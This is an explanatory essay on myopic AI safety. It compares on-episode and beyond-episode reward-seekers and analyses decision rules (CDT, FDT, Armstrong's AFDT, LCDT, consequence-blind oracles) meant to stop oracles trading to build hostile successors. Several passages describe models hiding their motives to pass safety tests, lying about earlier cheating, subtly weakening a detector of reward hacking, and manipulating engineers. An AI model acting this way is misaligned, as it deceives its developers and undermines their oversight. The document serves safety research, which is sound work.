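Even if training optimises each episode separately, the trained model may pursue reward in other episodes. One forum commenter observed that if training gives no feedback on behaviour across episodes, there is no particular pressure on a model to learn to respond to the episode boundary.

A 2026 forum post compares two kinds of reward-maximising agent. An on-episode reward-seeker wants only the reward for its current training episode. A beyond-episode reward-seeker wants reward for some larger group that it regards as itself, such as every copy of the same model.

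Whether a reward-seeker cares about reward beyond the current episode affects which offers a successor agent could make to it. Unlike an on-episode reward-seeker, a beyond-episode one might help create a successor in return for high rewards for later copies of the model. It would also have a reason to hide its intentions so that developers kept using it, whereas an on-episode reward-seeker loses nothing if they stop.

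The post gives a plausible reason models might start out caring about more than one episode. The text they learn from usually refers to an AI by its model name, as though all its copies were a single individual, and developers often train a consistent character into it. There is also some weak experimental evidence. Researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward, then asked it to write instructions for a system that would detect such behaviour. The model reasoned about how to make the detector subtly worse, even though nobody would use the detector in that episode.

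Further training would discourage beyond-episode reward-seeking if episodes affect one another. Suppose developers ask a model in a separate episode whether it cheated in an earlier one, and reward it for honesty. A beyond-episode reward-seeker might lie to protect its reward in the earlier episode, because a confession could lead developers to fix the flaw it had exploited. It would then receive less reward in the confession episode, so training would discourage the behaviour. Similarly, a model working on a shared program might neglect its own part to help another copy, and so receive less reward for its own work.

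These pressures are probably weak now because most training keeps episodes apart. Shared rewards could also have the opposite effect, because an agent benefits from helping its teammates when they all get the same reward. One commenter on that possibility noted that companies typically reward each model for its own answer.

Training pressure could also teach a beyond-episode reward-seeker to hide its motive so that training doesn't change that motive, which the post calls goal-guarding. The model might then be more likely to pass safety tests, because it would be trying to reach deployment.

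According to the post, on-episode reward-seeking is nevertheless more likely, partly because a small change in what a model regards as itself could turn one kind of reward-seeker into the other. A beyond-episode reward-seeker would also often be tempted to act on its motive during training. A model that wanted to make paperclips would know it couldn't make many during a coding exercise, but one that wanted reward for its other copies could often help them immediately. Training might then remove the motive before the model learned to hide it.

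For near-future systems, the post tentatively gives the following probabilities:

| Type of reward-seeker | Probability |
|---|---|
| On-episode | 55% |
| Beyond-episode, guards its goals | 25% |
| Beyond-episode, does not guard its goals | 20% |

These are personal estimates, and they apply only if the system is one of these three types. Redwood Research points out that a model's goal might instead be for training to reinforce each of its actions, or for developers to deploy it regardless of its reward. The estimates also depend on how developers train and use their models. For example, an on-episode reward-seeker could become a beyond-episode one during deployment if copies left notes that gradually changed one another's goals. Training that continued during deployment might push it back toward seeking on-episode reward if the episodes interacted.

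## Can a decision rule be designed that refuses such bargains?

Whether an oracle joins a bargain depends partly on how it reasons about other agents. Designers might therefore look for a way of reasoning that never leads to a bargain, even a profitable one. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls this a "dumb decision theory" and lists five requirements for it. It also judges how well causal decision theory (CDT) meets each one:

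| Requirement | Does CDT meet it? |
|---|---|
| Defect against a copy in a prisoner's dilemma, and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem | Yes |
| Cheat on any acausal trade, and be unable to pre-commit | Yes |
| Never reason about which of several agents it might be | Perhaps |
| Never pay in a counterfactual mugging | Yes |
| Never turn into, or create, an agent that follows a different kind of rule | No |

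The "perhaps" looks generous, since a CDT oracle will please a simulator if it thinks it is likely enough to be a copy.

The second "yes" also needs a qualification, because a CDT oracle can satisfy the requirement about trades and still help to create a hostile agent. In the two-oracle trade, each oracle earns 0.99 if both send manipulative answers and 0.8 if both are honest. If oracle 2 has visibly committed to manipulation, oracle 1 will manipulate too, because an honest answer would earn it only 0.008. None of the five requirements stops an agent from adapting to somebody else's commitment.

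One commenter felt a sense of doom at the idea that safety might depend on keeping very capable systems dumb in a few chosen ways, and compared it to holding a crocodile's mouth shut, which works because the muscles that open its jaws are much weaker than the ones that close them. A respondent said that such an agent needn't be dumb by its own standards, since it might think that agents that trade were giving up reward for nothing, but conceded that agents that do trade would earn more in the situations agents actually meet.

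### Why a CDT agent would stop following CDT

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, a clear box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the closed one. Suppose the predictor examines the agent on Monday and the agent chooses on Tuesday. A CDT agent then takes both boxes, because the prediction is already fixed, and gets $1,000.

On Sunday, however, the agent can still affect the prediction. If it rewrites itself to take one box, the predictor will see this on Monday and fill the closed box. CDT recommends the change because it would cause the agent to receive $1,000,000.

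This doesn't make the agent follow functional decision theory (FDT). MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) describes FDT as counting a choice's effects wherever and whenever the agent's algorithm runs. But if the predictor had examined the agent on Saturday, nothing the agent did on Sunday could have changed the prediction, and the agent would have no reason to give up the extra $1,000. A CDT agent therefore has a reason to become one that keeps bargains its partners can still respond to, while still ignoring older ones.

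A CDT agent might not make these commitments one at a time. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* discusses updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning about its situation. According to the post, an agent with limited computation can't just pre-commit instead, because it can't think through every possible commitment in advance. A CDT agent preparing for unknown partners might therefore adopt a general policy of keeping any bargain that, on Sunday, it would have wanted to be bound by.

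Predictors also give a CDT agent a more direct reason to change. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes a predictor that forecasts an agent's choice, repeats the forecast after the agent has chosen, and then observes the choice. A CDT agent expects the two forecasts to agree, but treats both as independent of its choice because the choice causes neither. It can see both forecasts match its choice any number of times without learning that they always will.

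Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) show how somebody could take money from such an agent. In an example with invented numbers, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the agent may buy at most one. The seller has put $4 in each box that she predicted the agent wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 80% of the time. She can predict the purchase of at most one box, so at least one must contain $4. The agent's estimates of what the boxes contain must therefore add up to at least $4, so it expects at least one box to hold $2 or more, and it buys that box. But the box it buys contains money only if the seller was wrong, so the agent pays $1 for an average of 80 cents.

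Whether a myopic oracle would change its decision rule depends on what it can do before its reward is final. If oracle 1 could commit to the manipulative answer before oracle 2 decides, it could raise its expected reward from 0.8 to 0.99. An oracle that can only print one answer can't do this unless the computation that chooses the answer can also alter itself. But an oracle that can print the design of a successor agent can choose the successor's decision rule, and has no reason to choose CDT if another rule would get the oracle more reward.

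Ordinary training probably doesn't solve this problem. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* expected policy-gradient training to teach reward-seeking agents to defect against copies of themselves and refuse counterfactual muggings, if the training included similar situations. But they thought the fifth requirement would be hard to guarantee, because long-term values seemed likely to prevail after enough reasoning.

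A property "tiles" if agents keep it over time. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. The decision rules in these results are versions of UDT. *Open Problems with Myopia* lists UDT and FDT as theories whose followers accept acausal trades, so the tiling results don't supply a stable rule for refusing such trades.

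### Armstrong's anti-FDT agent

Armstrong looked for a rule that would protect one counterfactual oracle even if other people ran their own oracles with weaker security or a different design. CDT wouldn't be enough, because an FDT oracle could commit to manipulation and a CDT oracle would adapt to that commitment. FDT would be no better, since two FDT oracles would both accept the trade. He combined the two rules in what he called an anti-FDT agent, or AFDT.

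Let U be the reward, a a possible output and a₀ a default output, such as a blank page. The notation do(…) means setting something to a chosen value and working out the effects, without inferring anything about what caused it. Each rule picks the output a that maximises one of these expected values:

CDT: E[ U | do(this output = a) ]

FDT: E[ U | do(the procedure's output = a) ]

AFDT: E[ U | do(the procedure's output = a₀), do(this output = a) ]

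"The procedure's output" covers every place where the agent's decision procedure runs. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, explains that this includes the agent's twin in a prisoner's dilemma. An AFDT agent uses this connection only to suppose that the twin produces the default.

If oracle 1 uses AFDT in the two-oracle trade, it reasons like this:

1. It supposes that its procedure outputs a blank page everywhere, including in oracle 2's model of it.
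2. It works out oracle 2's response. A blank page won't lead anyone to build an agent that rewards oracle 2 for manipulation. Oracle 2 would earn 0 for a manipulative answer and 0.8 for an honest one, so it answers honestly.
3. It treats oracle 2's honest answer as fixed and chooses its own answer by CDT. Manipulation would now earn it 0 and honesty 0.8, so it answers honestly.

If oracle 2 can follow this reasoning, it expects an honest answer from oracle 1 and does best to be honest itself.

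AFDT avoids the bad equilibrium here only because designers have picked a default that doesn't lead to it. If the default were the manipulative answer, oracle 1 would expect manipulation in return and would therefore send the manipulative answer.

Armstrong also considered a version without a default. The agent works out what FDT would do, assumes that its procedure does this everywhere, and then chooses by CDT. This agent would cheat on a deal in the prisoner's dilemma, but would knowingly keep any deal in which neither side gains by switching alone. The oracles' deal is of this type, so this version wouldn't prevent it.

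### Where AFDT goes wrong

An AFDT agent assumes that others respond to its default action, a₀, but a well-informed opponent will respond to what the agent actually does. If r₁ and r₂ give the best replies of the agent and its opponent, the agent outputs r₁(r₂(a₀)), while an opponent that can follow the calculation plays r₂(r₁(r₂(a₀))). This makes no difference for the two oracles, because both end up honest, but in other games it can greatly reduce the agent's payoff.

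In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Suppose an AFDT agent wants a match and its default is heads. It expects its opponent to show tails, so it shows tails too. The opponent foresees this and shows heads, so the AFDT agent loses every time.

AFDT can also do badly in games where both players want to coordinate. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Say that half a stag is worth 3, a hare is worth 1 and hunting a stag alone earns nothing. Two AFDT agents whose default is to hunt hares will each expect the other to do so, so both will hunt hares and get 1 each instead of 3.

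Armstrong accepts these losses so that the agent will refuse every deal. They might not matter much for an oracle that only answers questions, but they would make AFDT a poor rule for an agent with wider responsibilities.

A more serious difficulty is that another oracle could pretend to be inflexible. If oracle 2 really did send the manipulative answer regardless of what oracle 1 did, the last step of AFDT would have oracle 1 send one too, so oracle 2 benefits from appearing unable to do anything else. Oracle 1 has to notice that oracle 2 wouldn't choose manipulation if oracle 1 sent a blank page, because it would earn nothing.

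Oracle 2 might also be truly inflexible because an earlier agent built it that way to force the deal. Armstrong answers that oracle 1 should then consider what the earlier agent would have built if it had expected a blank page. This may require oracle 1 to know a lot about where oracle 2 came from, and the formula doesn't specify how far back to look.

One of Armstrong's commenters thought the formula might also fail to account for what oracle 2 knows. Oracle 1 can suppose that it will output a blank page without oracle 2 knowing this. The supposition changes oracle 2's prediction if oracle 2 predicts oracle 1 by running its code, but it may not if oracle 2 relies on a rumour about how oracle 1 behaves.

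AFDT fails the fifth requirement just as CDT does. Armstrong expects an AFDT agent to design successors that follow some other rule, so designers would have to ensure that neither training nor the oracle's own reasoning removed AFDT. An AFDT agent also needs to know its own position, which designers may be unable to guarantee.

### Which arrangements Armstrong considered safe

Armstrong's conclusions cover several combinations of oracles:

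| Type of oracle | Timing | Decision rules | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | No oracle's episode overlaps another's | Any | Safe if each knows its position |
| Counterfactual | Overlapping episodes | All CDT | Safe |
| Counterfactual | Overlapping episodes | All but one AFDT | Safe |
| Counterfactual | Overlapping episodes | A mixture of AFDT and CDT | Safe |
| Low-bandwidth | Simultaneous answers, in isolation | Any of the three combinations above | Safe |
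| Any | Overlapping episodes | All FDT, or a mixture of FDT and CDT | Dangerous |
| Low-bandwidth | Each sees the earlier answers | Any | Dangerous |

When all but one of the oracles run AFDT, the other can follow any rule, because it has nobody to trade with. The conclusion about CDT oracles assumes that they don't already expect manipulation from one another.

AFDT doesn't help low-bandwidth oracles that answer in turn, because its last step keeps the ordinary causal reasoning that drives the chain.

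### A rule that ignores influence on other agents

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes "lonely CDT" (LCDT), a decision rule meant to remove that kind of causal influence as well. An LCDT agent plans as though its choice couldn't affect any other agent's decisions or its own later ones.

The agent starts with a causal diagram that marks agents' decisions. On every path from its own choice to one of these decisions, it cuts the last link before the decision. It then needs an assumption about how the other agent will act, so it assigns fixed probabilities to its own options, works out how the other agent would act on average given those probabilities, and treats that behaviour as independent of what it actually does. It then chooses as causal decision theory (CDT) would.

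Consider the factory oracle again, but suppose that an automatic grader scores the answer and a successor could overwrite the score during the night. There are two paths from the answer to the score:

answer → grader → score

answer → engineer → successor → score

The grader isn't an agent, so the first path stays. The engineer is, so LCDT cuts the link from the answer to her. With invented numbers, suppose the grader gives 0.8 to an honest answer and 0 to a disguised agent design. If the oracle prints the design, there is a 90% chance that the engineer runs it and the successor changes the score to 1. The LCDT oracle's fixed probabilities imply a 5% chance of this, whatever it prints. The expected rewards are then:

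| | Honest answer | Disguised agent design |
|---|---|---|
| CDT oracle | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| LCDT oracle | 0.81 | 0.05 |

The CDT oracle prints the design, while the LCDT oracle answers honestly.

LCDT is also meant to prevent an agent from behaving badly now in order to benefit later. In one of the post's test problems, an agent earns 1 point each time it copies a human's action. The agent can predict the human's action in every round except the last, when the human acts at random. But if the agent has been wrong in every earlier round, the human copies it in the last one, which guarantees a match. Suppose there are ten rounds, with a match in the last worth 30 points. Copying correctly throughout earns 9 + 15 = 24 points on average, while getting the first nine wrong on purpose earns 30. A CDT agent therefore gets them wrong, but an LCDT agent copies correctly because it assumes its earlier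 choices can't affect the human.

LCDT comes closer than CDT or AFDT to meeting the fifth requirement. The agent treats its future self as another agent that it can't influence, so it sees no point in rewriting itself. For the same reason, it sees no point in building a successor, as long as its diagram marks the successor as an agent.

### The costs of LCDT

If the engineer enters the score herself, LCDT cuts that path as well. The oracle then expects the same reward for every answer and has no reason to prefer a good one. According to the post, an LCDT agent can't even ask a person to open a door, because it doesn't believe that asking would change what the person does.

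The proposal is therefore to use LCDT agents mainly to simulate other systems. The agent earns reward when its output matches what the other system would have produced. The main example is HCH, a hypothetical arrangement in which a person answers questions with help from simulated people, who can consult further simulated people. An LCDT agent can imitate HCH without influencing anyone in it, but a good imitation would reproduce any deceptive answer that HCH would give.

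Commenters on the post raised several objections:

- **The agent's picture of the world can contradict itself.** Suppose it burns a person's kite. It may be sure that the kite is gone and still give the person a 90% chance of flying it tomorrow. One commenter pictured the person going through the motions with an invisible kite. The factory example has the same fault, since an honest answer contains no dangerous program for the engineer to run. A defender of LCDT was willing to accept this, because the agent learns about the world with all the links in place and cuts them only when it decides. Still, an agent that makes plans in an impossible world may plan badly.

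- **It can change what another agent's decision does.** If a person is about to press one of two buttons, the agent can swap the wires behind them. It hasn't influenced the choice, but it has determined the result. One of the post's defenders replied that the agent would have no reason to hide the swap, so an overseer could notice it in training. The commenter accepted that it wouldn't try to hide the swap, but pointed out that it would have no reason to reveal it either. After developers had removed the tricks they noticed, the remaining ones would be those they had missed.

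- **It has to recognise agents.** If its model describes a person as a network of nerve cells and doesn't mark anyone as an agent, no link gets cut. The agent could then conclude that certain inputs to a biological network produce useful results, which amounts to manipulating someone. A successor that the model describes as a piece of software would cause the same problem.

- **It may not care what happens to agents, including itself.** An LCDT agent might delete itself to free some disk space, since it expects its future self to act in the same way regardless. The defence was that an agent that would do this in use would also do it in training, where developers could correct it. The objector worried that there would be harmful side effects in almost every environment containing people, which would leave a great deal to correct.

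- **A good simulation may itself contain agents.** An LCDT agent imitating HCH has to adjust its own simulation, but it ignores any effect that passes through an agent inside that simulation. The same defender called this a real concern, and suggested that the simulator might have to represent agents without creating any, which might not be possible efficiently.

Another comment described a bad agent that runs 1,000 copies of the LCDT agent and rewards a particular action. The bad agent could use a simple program to give the reward, and LCDT wouldn't cut the link to that program, because it isn't an agent.

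LCDT doesn't necessarily prevent the two-oracle trade either. Suppose oracle 1 expects that oracle 2's message will lead people to build a hostile agent, which will push a share price to a particular figure. Oracle 1 can earn a reward by forecasting that figure without influencing anybody. LCDT removes its reason to start such a scheme, but not its reason to forecast the result of somebody else's.

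### Oracles that are blind to their own influence

Rubi and Johannes, researchers mentored by Evan Hubinger, apply the same idea to oracles. They call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its prediction when deciding what to predict, and consequence-aware if it takes them into account. For example, a trusted oracle could make share prices rise or fall by forecasting either. If it were consequence-aware, it might choose the outcome that is easier to predict.

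They consider consequence-blindness equivalent to following LCDT for an oracle. Because LCDT is causal, the oracle ignores acausal effects. It also treats its decisions as having no influence on other agents, which rules out the remaining effects, since a prediction can affect the world only through an agent.

An oracle that predicts a world in which nobody reads its answer is not necessarily consequence-blind. Rubi and Johannes compare some of these counterfactual oracles to a person asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may answer to impress their friends in the real one. Rubi and Johannes think a counterfactual oracle is safer than an ordinary one only to the extent that it becomes consequence-blind.

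An oracle can also be consequence-blind while predicting the real world. It may have information that a certain computer will publish a forecast, but not that it is that computer. To predict the forecast, it might simulate the computer, which would simulate another copy of itself, and so on. This could settle on a self-fulfilling prediction that nobody chose.

One way to prevent such bargains is to replace the oracle, in its own model of the world, with a simpler forecaster. The fictional company makes a profit of 6 if nobody sees a forecast, and otherwise 4.2 plus 60% of the forecast. If the simpler forecaster always says 5, the oracle predicts 4.2 + 3 = 7.2. This is a single definite answer, but publishing it leads to a profit of 8.52. The oracle is therefore less accurate, and somebody has to choose the simpler forecaster carefully.

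According to Rubi and Johannes, nobody yet knows how to train an oracle to be consequence-blind. Past data contain no cases in which the oracle's own forecast changed the outcome, so a good score on them doesn't show what it will do when its forecasts can change outcomes. Training it only on answers that people don't see helps, but operators who want an answer badly enough may ask the question again in different words. People's response to the second answer can then affect the score of the first.

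A reader of *Oracle paper*, a forum post about the counterfactual and low-bandwidth designs, suggested having the oracle assume that people will ignore all its future answers too. This might cover repeated questions to the same oracle, but not another company's oracle.

### Two honest predictors that confirm each other

The forecasters of share prices and crop yields described earlier present a harder problem. Each predicts a world shaped by the other's answer, so their honest predictions can both encode the same hostile agent, even though neither forecaster is pursuing a reward or making a deal. The commenter who described them pointed out that neither myopia nor CDT prevents this, since neither forecaster is planning ahead or trying to influence anything.

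Rubi and Johannes give a more ordinary example in which OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Like the profit forecasters that learned from each other, these oracles keep adjusting to each other's answers until they reach a self-fulfilling forecast or run out of computation. The same can happen with a single oracle that predicts a world in which it doesn't exist, because people in that world still want an answer and may build another oracle.

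The commenter's proposed repair uses a logical counterfactual, which means supposing that a computation gives a different result than it really does. Each oracle supposes that its own algorithm outputs nothing, wherever anyone runs or predicts it. In that world, the other oracle is on its own and can make a safe prediction. The first step of AFDT is similar, except that in the commenter's repair the oracle predicts the resulting world instead of choosing a reply to it.

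For the fictional company, the repair ends the loop after two steps. Oracle 1 predicts what would happen if its algorithm output nothing. In that case, oracle 2 would be the only one forecasting, and it would make the same assumption about its own algorithm and predict a profit of 6. People would read this forecast and the company would make 7.8, so oracle 1 predicts 7.8.

The commenter argued that the method would make any number of oracles safe by induction, since each oracle removes itself and leaves a smaller group. In the company example, though, adding oracles moves the answer closer to the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5. If people act on the average forecast, three oracles each predict 8.88, and ten each predict about 10.45. The induction starts from an ordinary forecast of 6 and gives a definite answer, so there is no obvious point at which a hostile design would enter. But the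 final answer still depends on the oracles' influence.

The repair also requires oracle 2, inside oracle 1's imagined world, to know that oracle 1 outputs nothing. Another commenter objected that oracle 2 wouldn't automatically know this. If it still expects a normal answer, it will simulate oracle 1 and restart the loop. The proposer replied that each oracle would search its simulation for every process with the same logical structure as itself, including other agents' attempts to predict it, and delete what those processes produce.

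He compared this to simulating the world in detail and changing the result to 7 whenever anyone calculates the millionth digit of pi. Mathematics books in the simulation would then give 7 as the millionth digit, and their counts of 7s would be off by one. He acknowledged that it might be hard to define formally what counts as a computation. He also thought that mixing the two types of oracle would be dangerous, though he wasn't sure.

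FDT has a similar gap. The philosopher Schwarz objects that its proponents don't explain how to work out what would follow from an impossible supposition, such as an algorithm giving an output that it can't give. CDT raises some similar questions. Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents* that the operation CDT uses to suppose a different act can be interpreted in several ways. But the supposed act is at least usually possible.

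It is also unclear when two algorithms count as the same. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* discusses the philosopher Will MacAskill's example of a foreign calculator that shows negative answers without a minus sign and positive answers with one. MacAskill thinks there is no fact about whether it runs the same algorithm as an ordinary calculator. The post proposes treating two processes as equivalent if someone can find and test a way of relabelling the inputs and outputs that makes them match. The match may be partial, and an agent can assign a probability to its being real.

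These methods might help an oracle find other processes that reproduce its answer, but the decision rule in the post uses them for a different purpose. Its agent starts with the choice CDT recommends, looks for matches it can profit from and acts on the most profitable one. It would therefore cooperate with a copy, which designers of a dumb decision theory want to prevent.

Missing a match is also more serious for an oracle trying to delete its own influence than for an agent following the post's rule. The agent falls back on CDT if it finds no match, and at worst loses a profitable opportunity. The oracle has to find every process that matters, because a single accurate prediction of its answer, left in place, could restart the loop.
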